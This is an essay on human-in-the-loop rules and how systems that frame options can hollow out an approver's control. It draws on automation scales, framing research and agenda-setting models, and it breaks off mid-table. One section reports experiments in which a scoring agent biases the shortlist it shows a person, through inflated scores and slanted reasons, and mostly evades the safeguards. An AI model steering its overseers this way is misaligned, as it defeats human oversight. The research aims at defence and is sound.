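# Human-in-the-loop requirements and meaningful human control when the system frames the options

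## What human-in-the-loop requirements are for

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a person must approve or supervise an automated system's decisions. Such rules now cover systems that score loan applicants, rank job candidates, flag abnormalities on mammograms, adjust welfare payments and propose military targets. The rationale is that automated systems make mistakes, and a person who must approve a decision or can stop it should be able to prevent the worst mistakes and answer for the outcome.

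The operator is the person who approves or supervises the system's output and formally answers for the decision. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use and employs the operator. For instance, a radiologist is an operator and the hospital is a deployer. The roles are less clear with AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps on their own, such as editing files or making payments. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents ask their ordinary users for permission as they work, so the user is also the overseer.

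The same paper traces the phrase "human in the loop" to several older practices. In aviation, it meant a person who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it meant a person who authorises grave actions. In machine learning, it meant a person whose answers help train the model, which has little to do with control. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that the phrase now covers both an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation.

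### In, on and out of the loop

A system with a human *in* the loop acts only after the operator approves. With a human *on* the loop, it acts unless the operator stops it. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody can approve or stop its individual decisions.

Baum and Laux describe the in-the-loop operator as a gate and the on-the-loop operator as a switch. When the operator does nothing, no decision is made if the operator is a gate, but the system's decision stands if the operator is a switch. On this account, any mandatory sign-off is a gate, even if it has become so routine that the operator approves without looking at anything. Baum and Laux say that this position in the procedure is not enough, and that the operator also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it.

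One person can hold several positions relative to the loop at once. For example, a self-driving car might wait for the driver to confirm each lane change (in the loop), pick its own route unless the driver overrides it (on the loop), and brake in an emergency faster than any driver could react. Saying that "there is a human in the loop" therefore means little without specifying which decision the human is in the loop for.

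Writers on civil uses have added other terms. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, has a level of plain human control below the three loop positions. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) follows a 2019 European Union text in placing a "human in command" above them, with ultimate authority over the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. It also describes the trade-offs of each arrangement. Approving every decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and under a heavy caseload it becomes rubber-stamping. Supervision with a veto is faster but depends on vigilance, which fades. Aggregate review can handle any volume, but reviewers discover harm to individuals late.

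Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) said that human approval before action is the current default, and many expected a move to human supervision with a veto as confidence in the systems grows. One, speaking of the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and expected them to be released gradually. A defence-surveillance project was the exception, because national law there requires human responsibility for lethal decisions whatever the technology can do.

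### Ten levels and four stages

The loop terms describe whether a person can let a decision through or stop it, but not how much of the decision the machine has already prepared. An older scale describes this better. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of how people and computers could share the work of operating remote-controlled vehicles and mechanical arms under water. Fully autonomous robots were not yet feasible, so Sheridan and Verplank set out the degrees between full human control and full autonomy. Most later writers use a condensed version of their table, which is reproduced in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) and paraphrased below.

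| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Finds the alternatives, chooses and acts |
| 2 | Offers the complete set of alternatives | Chooses from the full set |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Chooses from a shortlist |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Takes it or looks elsewhere |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion after approval | Approves or refuses |
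| 6 | Acts after a limited time for objections | May veto within that time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | May ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to | May or may not hear of it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing |

Baum and Laux locate the break between gate and switch between levels 5 and 6, where a need for approval turns into a chance to veto. But the scale also moves between levels 2 and 4, where the person still does the choosing throughout. What changes there is who produces the alternatives. Suppose that a situation allows twelve lawful actions. At level 2 the person sees twelve and discards eleven. At level 3 the person sees perhaps three, and the computer has already discarded nine. At level 4 the person sees one. The formal act of choosing looks much the same in each case, though the operator's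 share of the discarding has fallen from eleven actions to two and then to none. (Even level 2 rests on trust, since only someone who knows the field can tell whether a "complete" set is complete.)

Shortlists are common in practice. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covers 36 papers on systems in which a person and a program explore data together through charts. In 20 of the papers, the program offered a few options instead of the whole range.

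Johnson and colleagues doubt the numbering's implication that a machine which only offers a shortlist has little power. They ask whether fetching options is really a lower level of autonomy than selecting one if whoever fetches them can also filter them and the recipient has no other way to find out what the options are. They also ask who holds the power in such a relationship, but do not settle the question.

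They also warn against reading too much into the scale. Its original title confined it to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole systems and teams. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) goes further and rejects the assumption that more automation always reduces human control. It treats the two as separate dimensions and recommends designs that score high on both. That objection is sound within limits, since a program that searches thoroughly and shows everything it found can leave a person better placed to decide than someone working alone. The scale is still useful for the narrower purpose of identifying who produced the alternatives.

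Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) supplied the other half of the picture. They divided the work that a machine can take over into four classes of function, which later writers treat as stages:

- acquiring information;
- analysing it;
- selecting a decision or action;
- carrying the action out.

A designer can automate each of these to a different degree. An approval requirement usually attaches near the end, between selection and action. By then the system may have gathered the facts, decided what they indicate and settled on a proposal without anyone having to agree. Johnson and colleagues show how little this can leave to the person, using a slightly altered version of level 6. The computer gets the options, selects the action, starts it and reports on it, while the person makes requests and approves. The scale puts this arrangement only a little past the middle, even though the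 machine is fully autonomous in the sense that it can do the whole task unaided.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" grew out of the suspicion that a human's presence might provide little control. An early source is *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from Article 36, a British NGO that works to prevent harm from weapons. The British government had promised Parliament that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would then be "only a small technical step" and could be lawful.

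Article 36 answered that "human control" was too vague to rule anything out, because somebody always sets some parameters for a mission, and that alone is clearly not enough. The organisation asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three minimum conditions. The operator and those who plan the attack need adequate information, a person must start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. The required information includes the reasons why any specific object "has been suggested as a target". So Article 36 was already considering a system that proposes targets and a person who approves them, and did not think that approval was sufficient by itself.

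The phrase spread quickly and lost some precision. UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, observed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which made it unclear whether the control was to be over the weapon, some of its functions or each attack. By April 2016 the concept had its own place in the expert talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Moyes's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) set out Article 36's thinking for that meeting. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), used the phrase to define the weapons it opposed as those that would select and engage targets without such control.

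The same idea has since spread to civil policy. Mitchell and colleagues report that governance frameworks for high-risk AI require people to keep meaningful control and make the final decision. They trace the practice of having an AI agent ask its user before a consequential step back to the weapons debate. The problem UNIDIR describes is harder in civil settings, because an attack is a fairly distinct event, whereas control over "the decision" in a benefits office or a bank might mean control over one case, the rule that sorts the cases, or the results for everybody.

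### What the person should add

People who call for a human in the loop usually expect one or more of four things.

The most common hope behind human-in-the-loop requirements is that the operator will catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues argue that because designers want agents to be flexible, nobody can list in advance all the sequences of actions they might take, and testing before release cannot find every failure. So somebody has to judge the system's conduct while it runs. This depends on the operator noticing what is wrong, and automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion against other available evidence, makes that less likely.

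The second expectation is that a person will supply context, since they may know things that are not in the data or see that a rule fits a case badly. *AI and Human Oversight* argues for oversight partly on the grounds that AI often has a poor grasp of human values and experience. Article 36 makes a stronger version of this argument about war. The law forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, but no formula fixes where "excessive" begins. Deciding that takes a moral judgement, and on this view better software would not remove the need for one.

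The third reason is accountability. If a decision turns out badly, there should be a person who can explain it and bear the consequences. The fourth is dignity, the idea that someone who stands to lose a life or a livelihood should have the matter weighed by another human being. This is a different kind of reason because it would hold even if the operator made no fewer mistakes than the machine. Human Rights Watch makes a similar argument when it objects that fully autonomous weapons would contravene the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, the two standards in the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision of the law of war.

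A requirement can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. For example, a signature on a form gives the public someone to blame, even if the signer never had a realistic chance of catching the error. Meaningful control, as the term is used below, is control that is real enough to serve the purposes people require it for. Nominal control exists in the procedure but makes little or no difference to outcomes.

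### Sixty files out of five thousand

In an invented case, a benefits office has 5,000 open claims. A system reads them all and picks 60 for attention. For each one, it shows a benefits officer three possible actions in ranked order, with a written reason. In one file, the actions might be to suspend the payment, reduce it, or demand documents within ten days. The officer must approve one, and nothing happens in that file until she does.

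She is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, so the office can truthfully report that it has a human in the loop. The arrangement also has a legitimate purpose, which is to save time. At ten minutes a file, reading all 5,000 claims would take her more than 800 hours, while reading 60 takes ten hours.

But she comes in only after the system has gathered the records, judged which claims look wrong and drawn up the actions, which covers the first two of the four stages and most of the third. This arrangement is at level 3 on the ten-level scale, and the ranking and written reason bring it closer to level 4. She is not in the loop at all for the other 4,940 claims, so if one of those claimants has been underpaid for a year, she will not see the file. Suppose also that in one of the 60 claims, the claimant's income jumped because an employer paid several months of arrears at once. It would be sensible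 to telephone and ask, but that is not one of the three actions, so she approves the mildest of them, and this is enough for the office to comply with its rule.

If she were on the loop instead, the top-ranked action might take effect at five o'clock unless she stopped it, but she would still be looking at the same 60 files and the same three actions.

The officer approves everything the office does in these files, but the system has already chosen which cases she sees, which actions she can take and how each action is described. Does her approval still give her control over what the office does?

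## What it means for a system to frame a decision

Whether the benefits officer's approval gives her control depends on what the system did to her files before she opened them. Framing here means choosing the cases, options, order, defaults, descriptions and categories before the operator decides. Psychologists often use the word only for changes in wording.

### The same facts in different words

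*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) defines a decision frame as the decision-maker's conception of the available actions, their outcomes and the chances that link the two. This conception depends partly on how someone formulates the problem and partly on the decision-maker's habits and character.

Their best-known problem concerns a disease that would kill 600 people. They asked 152 students to choose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group 78%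 took the gamble, compared with 28% in the first.

This is *equivalence framing*, because the two descriptions state the same facts. *Effects of News Frames on Perceived Risk, Emotions, and Learning* contrasts it with *emphasis framing*, which highlights different facts that may all be true but do not give the same information. One objection to the disease problem is that "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated, so the descriptions may not be fully equivalent. But DeKay (2026) reports in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* that the effect persists when the descriptions leave nothing out. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* reports that the effect varies in size between versions of the task but does not disappear.

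A system that prepares decisions can do much more than reword them. It can give the officer different facts, different actions or different files.

### Five layers in one file

Suppose the claimant whose income jumped had received three months of back pay from his employer in March on top of his normal wage, so his recorded income was four times the usual amount. The system's frame for this file has five layers: the words and evidence attached to it, the order of the actions and any default, the actions listed, the selection of this file from the 5,000, and the categories and goals built into the score. Changing one layer at a time shows how much of each layer the officer can notice.

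The reason on the screen might truthfully be given as "Income in March was four times the declared amount" or "The employer paid three months of arrears in March". If the reviewer opens the payslips, she can check either sentence and see what the first one leaves out. She can therefore catch a slanted description, as long as she has time and the original records are available. The check is weaker if a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) has condensed the records first. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that, on average, models' summaries shifted the sentiment of the source text in 21.86% of cases and leaned disproportionately on its beginning in 5.94%. Sentiment is a crude measure, since a summary could match the tone of the records and still omit the arrears.

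**Order and default.** Now suppose the words stay the same but "suspend the payment" moves to the top of the list with its box already ticked. She can see the order and the tick, but not why suspension comes first or what she would have chosen from a differently ordered list. She might spot a pattern if suspension came first in every file. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (2026) describes a similar choice in tutoring software. Showing a hint by default after repeated errors shifts effective control towards accepting the system's help, while requiring learners to ask for hints leaves more of the decision with them.

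**Options.** Telephoning the claimant is not on the list, and nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. The officer can notice the gap only if she already knows about the action from the rulebook, a colleague or years of working without the system. Someone who learned the job from this screen may never think of it. In the tutoring example, the learner can ask for a hint, try again, ask a follow-up question, wait or give up. Asking a teacher or checking a textbook is "either unavailable or invisible" in the system's list.

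A system frames a decision partly by choosing which cases the officer sees. In this example, it picks 60 of 5,000 claims for her to review and looks only for overpayments. If it looked for underpayments too, it might replace 20 of the 60 files, but she could not tell from the files that the selection had changed. To find underpayments the system missed, she would have to open claims it did not pick. Checking a random 100 of the other 4,940 would take her about 17 hours at ten minutes each, and if one in fifty of those claimants were underpaid, she would find about two.

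**Categories and goals.** The screen gives the file a risk score of 87, which could measure the chance that the office has overpaid, the amount it could recover, or the mismatch between two income records. For the man with the arrears, the mismatch is large even if the office can recover nothing. The officer cannot tell from the file which one the score measures, so she needs documentation from the deployer or the vendor. This layer also shapes the others, because the definition of risk determines which files she sees and which actions look sensible.

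The wording is the easiest layer for her to check, but checking it does not help if the system never showed her the right action or the right file.

Framing is not a defect in itself, since somebody or something has to pick the 60 files, and even alphabetical order would be a frame. Systems can also widen a person's choices. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of a navigation system that detects a road closure and proposes routes the driver did not know about. Similarly, a better benefits system might suggest telephoning the employer when the officer would not have thought of it. Her control depends on whether the list adds to the actions she would have considered or replaces them.

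### Informing, persuading, manipulating and deciding

Informing means giving the officer facts that help her judge, such as the payslip that shows the arrears. Informing always involves some framing, because somebody has to select the facts. Persuading means giving her reasons to prefer one action. She can see that she is being given an argument, and she can answer it.

Manipulation is harder to define. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, uses an existing definition of it as technologically mediated influence that covertly exploits vulnerabilities in how people decide. A false countdown clock on the officer's screen would qualify, but listing suspension first would not be enough by itself. *Self++* (2026), a design framework for AI in extended reality, similarly holds that because some framing is inevitable, whether a nudge manipulates depends more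 on how it works and whether the person can see which way it pushes. The framework would let an AI system act as a "choice architect" only if users can always recognise, contest and revise how it shapes their choices. That test is reasonable for order and wording but much harder to meet for a missing option, because the officer cannot contest an omission she has not recognised.

A frame can also steer someone without deceiving or exploiting them. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, a paper on AI advice to organisations, cites the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow's result that a person who designs the signals someone else receives can limit which beliefs, and therefore which actions, the recipient can reach. To apply this to the officer's 60 files, suppose the office has overpaid 18 of the claimants and she suspends a payment only when an overpayment is at least as likely as not.

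- If the system marks exactly those 18 files, she suspends 18 payments.
- If it marks those 18 and 18 others, she suspends 36, because a marked file is still as likely as not to involve an overpayment.

Nobody has told her anything false, and she may know exactly how the marks work. The number of suspensions doubles anyway.

Deciding means settling the outcome. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), an economic model of online shopping, illustrates how this differs from framing. In the model, an AI *assistant* changes which two products a shopper compares, and the shopper still picks between them. The shopper sees two products just as before, so counting the options would not reveal that the frame had changed. An AI *agent* selects one product itself, and the shopper decides only whether to buy it. The benefits officer still has three actions to compare, but if the system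 sent her only its top-ranked one, she could only accept or reject it, like the agent's customer.

### The selection function

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, give the power to set the list a formal definition. They work at the AI laboratory of Grupo Santander, a bank, and are concerned with AI agents in regulated industries. They write the selection function as

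S: (C, X) → P(Y)

where Y is the set of all actions that the rules allow, C is the agent's internal state, X is the context, and P(Y) is the collection of all possible subsets of Y. The function takes what the agent has worked out and the situation it is in, and returns the subset of actions that the person will see. An agent with sole control of this function can leave out admissible actions, favour some through its scores, and shape the reasons that accompany them. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz call the first of these *selection-by-negation*.

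Suppose the law allows twelve actions in the arrears case and the system shows the officer three. There are 220 possible lists of three. The system chooses one of them, and the officer then chooses one of the three actions on it. The count doesn't measure how much the lists differ in their consequences. The officer has formal authority over the file, but whoever controls the list may hold much of the real authority.

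The paper therefore splits an agent's autonomy into three parts that can vary separately: cognition, selection and action. An approval requirement restricts action but can leave selection unrestricted. This can lead to what de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz call *cosmetic alignment*, in which every option on the list passes every rule and the records are in order, but the outcomes drift from what the organisation intended. In the benefits office, all three actions would be lawful and the log would show an approval for each file.

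Their remedy is to have a separate program with no goals of its own, instead of the agent, generate a deliberately broad set of candidates. The agent scores them and writes the reasons. A fixed procedure then filters the candidates and draws the final ones partly by lottery, and a last check requires arguments for and against each one and shuffles their order. They tested this on 15 tasks in three financial settings against five kinds of attack by the scoring agent. With all the safeguards on, 45% of attacks still biased the output without triggering a block. Across all configurations, inflating the scores worked 83% of the time, slanting the reasons worked 30% of the time, and tampering with the order never worked.

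De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz conclude that the design stops an agent from guaranteeing an outcome but not from favouring one. Their experiment used a small pool of candidates and few runs for each combination, and it involved no human decision-makers. They also ran no attack based on omission, since the agent in this design cannot remove candidates. That is reasonable, but the program that generates the candidates can still omit options. If its author never thought of telephoning the claimant, the officer won't see that option.

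### Limits that come from the vendor

The deployer may not fully control the frame either. Many organisations buy access to a language model that a vendor has already trained towards values such as safety and honesty, a process called alignment. Park, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, describes three levels of control. The vendor sets the alignment, the organisation writes the instructions and designs the workflow, and the user asks questions and applies judgement. An organisation can act on the second and third levels but cannot undo the vendor's alignment.

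Park calls the range of recommendations that remains the *behavioural feasible set*. Ask a model the same question many times and it will recommend each action with some frequency. Let p₀ be this pattern under a neutral prompt, and p the pattern after the organisation adds context. The feasible set contains every p that satisfies

D(p ‖ p₀) ≤ κ

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and κ is the largest divergence that the vendor's training allows.

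With two options, suppose that the model normally favours option B, so that p₀ is now simply the probability of B. To reverse the recommendation, the organisation must push that probability below one half. The divergence grows as the probability moves away from p₀, so the cheapest reversal lies just past one half. A reversal is therefore possible only if κ is at least

κ_rev = ½ ln(0.5 / p₀) + ½ ln(0.5 / (1 − p₀))

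This comes to about 0.51 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) when p₀ is 0.90, 1.61 when it is 0.99 and 2.76 when it is 0.999. A model that recommends B 99 times in 100 therefore needs about three times as many nats to change its recommendation as one that recommends B 90 times in 100.

Park's first study used 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination in a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can keep producing and monitor it (A) or stop and find the source (B). Option B always fitted the vendors' published values. Each model saw each dilemma in a neutral version and in three versions that added pressure from either shareholders, a looming bankruptcy or competitors who had already chosen A. Park drew 50 answers per version of each dilemma, or 4,000 per model. Park counted a reversal when a model that favoured B in the neutral version chose it less than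 half the time under pressure.

| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured B or was evenly split | Average share of B, neutral version | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment | 10 of 20 | 0.49 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment | 19 of 20 | 0.89 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

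Neither commercial model reversed in any dilemma about physical safety or honesty. The two models differed most on the welfare of third parties such as suppliers' workers, where GPT reversed in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%. Park concludes that an organisation's choice of vendor partly determines which trade-offs it can still negotiate.

The second study asked the two Llama versions to rank five groups (shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability) in eight business decisions. The model put shareholders first in 69% of answers before alignment and 28% after. The share of answers that put customers first rose from 8% to 42%. The rankings remained about equally uneven, with a distance from equal weighting of 0.316 before alignment and 0.300 after. Park interprets this as alignment replacing one bias with another. For the benefits office, this would mean that a ranked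 list could reflect priorities among different groups' interests that nobody in the office had chosen.

The evidence for a shift in defaults is good, but the evidence that organisations cannot undo it is weaker. The models had to answer with a single letter, A or B, so they could not give reasons, attach conditions or propose a third course, such as continuing production while tracing the contamination. Park wrote both options, so the first study measures which option a model picks, not which options it would list. The pressure was also only a sentence or two long. A model that keeps its answer after reading a line about angry shareholders might still change it after reading ten pages of relevant law and local facts.

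The comparison with the unaligned Llama is also hard to interpret. In nine of its ten eligible dilemmas, that model started with between 50% and 62% for option B, so a small shift counted as a reversal. Answers this close to 50% may mean that the model had not learned to follow instructions rather than that it was flexible. Alignment and training to follow instructions were also applied together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

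The formula should also be used with care, because κ is not observable. GPT and Claude both chose B in every neutral trial, so the formula gives them the same threshold, but GPT reversed 15 times and Claude once. In several dilemmas, adding one or two sentences took GPT from always choosing B to never choosing it. An organisation therefore cannot judge how rigid a model is from the neutral baseline alone.

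The second study never asked the models to change their rankings, so it does not show whether they could. Another problem is that its measure of inequality gives any single ranking of five groups a score of 0.40, however slight the preference behind it.

Rigidity is sometimes appropriate. A good human adviser would also refuse to recommend launching a product that may have a serious safety fault, even if the company were short of money. Park accepts that some constraints are beneficial and recommends testing a model in each area before giving it authority, then again after each update. The practical danger is that an operator will take a recommendation as a response to the case in front of her when the model would have given it in almost any case.

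### Options that exist before anyone chooses

Ji, a researcher at the University of Waterloo and the Mila institute, examines an earlier step, how a situation becomes a set of options. In Ji's account, an AI system can shape the question an institution is asking well before anyone answers it. An agency that wants to know who needs help may end up forecasting what each person will cost, a college looking for merit may end up comparing scores, and whether someone should get an opportunity may become whether they clear a cut-off. These definitions then determine which futures an institution recognises and which look realistic or responsible. On this view, the options are never neutral, and a person choosing from them is choosing among descriptions that others have already authorised.

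Ji is mainly concerned with major life decisions, such as choosing a career. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called such decisions *opting*. They change the person who makes them, are hard to reverse and rule out other lives the person could have led. She contrasted opting with *converting*, in which coercion moves a person into a new outlook, and *drifting*, in which a person slides into a future through small steps. Ji argues that AI systems can produce an *illusion of opting*. The person sees ranked paths, accepts one and feels that the choice was their own, although the system had already made that path look sensible and the others easy to overlook. This can happen even with many options and no pressure from anyone.

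Ji also criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the operator. A judge or caseworker may use a system sensibly while the person affected has no way to question how it describes them. In the benefits office, the man with the arrears might receive a letter offering repayment over six months or twelve. Neither option lets him show that he owes nothing. His case is smaller than the ones Ji has in mind but has the same structure. Giving the officer a longer list of actions would not necessarily change the letter the man receives.

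Paper forms, career advisers and human caseworkers also shaped people's options before they chose. Ji accepts that families, teachers and institutions always influence people's aspirations, but claims that AI compresses these slow and varied influences into one fast, coherent path before the person has had time to test it. This is plausible for someone with few other sources of advice, but Ji argues philosophically and does not measure whether AI systems narrow people's options more than the institutions they replace.

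## Why the power to approve is not the power to decide

An operator who is careful, unbiased and free to refuse can still approve actions she would not have chosen. Economists and political scientists have explained how this happens in companies, local referendums and courtrooms, though their work was not about AI. In their models, the person with the final say loses control even though she reasons correctly and has no fatigue or automation bias.

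### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have the right to overrule a company's board but limited control over it.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose one project, or none, from several that look alike at first. At least one is so bad that picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. Each can put effort into learning what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior succeeds, she picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate succeeds, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his choice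 serves her interests.

She may refuse his proposal, but she has nothing better to put in its place, so she accepts. The subordinate then has real authority without any formal authority. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB

A little more checking therefore benefits her in proportion to 1 − αe. She has less reason to check the better informed the subordinate is and the closer his interests are to hers. Suppose the system in the benefits office finds its preferred action in 90% of files, and that action is worth 80% as much to the officer as the best one. The benefit of a little more checking is then proportional to 0.28. If the vendor raises the two figures to 99% and 95%, the benefit falls to about a fifth of what it was, proportional to about 0.06. The officer then checks less, with good reason, but she also knows less about the files in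 which the system is wrong.

The same equations show what the right to overrule is worth. Compare this arrangement with one in which the subordinate's choice is final whenever he has one. If both people put in the same effort as before, the superior loses

E × e × (1 − α) × B

The officer's right to overrule the system matters only when both have the facts and they favor different actions. With the original figures for the system, that right is worth 1.8% of the value of the best action if she finds out the facts for herself in 10% of files. It is worth 9% if she does so in half the files, although her formal authority is the same in both cases.

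Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate. One is overload, since a superior with many subordinates has less time for each. Another is urgency. If investigating a proposal would delay a product that will soon be obsolete, the superior investigates only briefly, or not at all if she trusts the subordinate enough. A subordinate whose proposal she would dislike may therefore have a reason to submit it late, although the lateness could make her suspicious.

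They also argue that the best-run firms always overload their managers to some extent, because subordinates who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good projects. This defence of overload mostly fails for software, because a program does not search less thoroughly after an officer rejects its proposals. A heavy caseload may save the benefits office money, but it does not make the system search more thoroughly.

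An uninformed superior can still have some power. In a variant of the model, one of the projects would harm her and the subordinate can prove which ones would not. She can then refuse to approve anything until he rules out the harmful one. Similarly, a rule against suspending a payment without seeing the payslips would give the officer some real authority even in a file she knows nothing about, as long as she has time to read them.

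### A proposal she can only accept or refuse

Even with more information, the officer may know which action she wants and be unable to choose it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, study this situation in local referendums on public spending. An official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget, and the voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, they get a fallback set by law, such as last year's budget or nothing. Romer and Rosenthal call the official the agenda setter and assume that he wants the largest budget the voters will pass.

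We can apply this to a benefits file by placing the possible actions on a line from 0 to 10, where 0 means doing nothing and 10 means stopping all payments and recovering every pound in dispute. The officer wants 4, which might mean holding back a small part of the payment until the claimant sends his payslips. She dislikes moving above 4 as much as moving the same distance below it. The proposer wants 10, and if the officer refuses the proposal, the office closes the file at 0.

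Refusing and accepting 8 both leave her four steps from the action she wants, so she will accept anything up to 8. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that people accept when they are indifferent.) A proposer who knows this offers 8. She understands the proposal fully and approves it willingly, but the result is twice as severe as the one she wanted.

If refusal leaves the file at 3 instead, she is only one step from her preferred action, 4, and the most she will accept falls to 5. Whenever the fallback is below 4, her limit is 8 minus the fallback. If she can amend the proposal, she changes it to 4, and neither the fallback nor the proposer's wishes matter. Letting her choose from a list does not have the same effect, because she still picks 8 from a list of 8, 9 and 10.

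The officer in this example never refuses anything, so her override rate is zero, but her right to refuse has moved the proposal from 10 to 8. Aghion and Tirole warn that counting how often superiors overrule subordinates can understate the superiors' influence, since people hold back proposals they expect to fail.

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the role of the fallback with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will accept, although a standard cost-benefit analysis would ignore the old bridge's condition when choosing the size of the new one. They expected the same pattern in Oregon's school districts, where the amount a district could raise without a vote depended on its tax base in 1916. They predicted that, other things equal, districts with a low 1916 base would now be spending more, but they were still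 developing a way to test this. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that control of the agenda alone seems to be enough to control a group's decision within some range of circumstances, but that nobody yet knew the limits of that range.

The model also implies that voters can be better off when the official may raise some money without asking them, because rejecting a proposal then no longer means having no school. In the benefits office, suppose a letter asking for payslips goes out automatically in every selected file and counts as 3 on the line. The officer can no longer approve or reject that letter, but she can now refuse a suspension without leaving the claim unexamined, so the proposer can get no more than 5. She would have less control over the result if the rule required her approval for every step, including the letter.

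### When the operator does nothing

The fallback also distinguishes human-in-the-loop designs, where a file the officer leaves alone stays at 0, from human-on-the-loop designs, where it gets the system's action. If she reads every file and can stop an action without effort or penalty, the outcome is the same under both designs, because she stops anything above 8 and the proposer therefore offers 8.

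The designs produce different outcomes when she cannot read everything. Suppose that the proposer gains in proportion to the severity of the actions that take effect, and that she reads only a fraction q of the files before the deadline. On the loop, a proposal of 8 takes effect in every file. A proposal of 10 takes effect only in the files she does not read, so the proposer gains an average of 10(1 − q) per file, which is more than 8 when q is below 0.2. If she reads fewer than one file in five, the proposer therefore gains more by proposing the most severe action in every file, even though she vetoes some of them.

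In the loop, unread files stay at 0, so the proposer gains nothing by proposing 10. Requiring approval therefore gives claimants better protection against actions that nobody has looked at, but genuine overpayments continue in the files that the officer does not reach. The protection is also lost if she clears the queue by clicking "approve" on files she hasn't read, because those files then get whatever the system proposed, as they would on the loop.

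Refusing may also burden the officer. Aghion and Tirole model an arrangement close to the on-the-loop design, which they call contingent delegation. The subordinate starts work without permission, and the superior can stop it afterwards but bears some burden for doing so. She stops it only when the harm she would prevent outweighs that burden. On the officer's line, suppose the paperwork for stopping an action bothers her as much as two steps would. Stopping then leaves her six steps worse off than her ideal, four for the fallback and two for the paperwork. The most severe action, 10, is also six steps away, so she lets it stand. The same thing happens in the loop if the office demands written reasons for refusals but not for approvals.

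### The prosecutor and the judge

In the agenda-setter model, everyone knows what each option involves. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) considers a person who may choose any option but depends on someone else for the facts. In its example, a judge must convict or acquit. She knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides how to investigate, including whom to summon, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the experts. The law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

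Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The judge acquits everybody if there is no investigation, and convicts the 30 guilty defendants if there is a complete one. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones, which is another 30. When the result points to guilt, the chance that the defendant is guilty is 30 in 60, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

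| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
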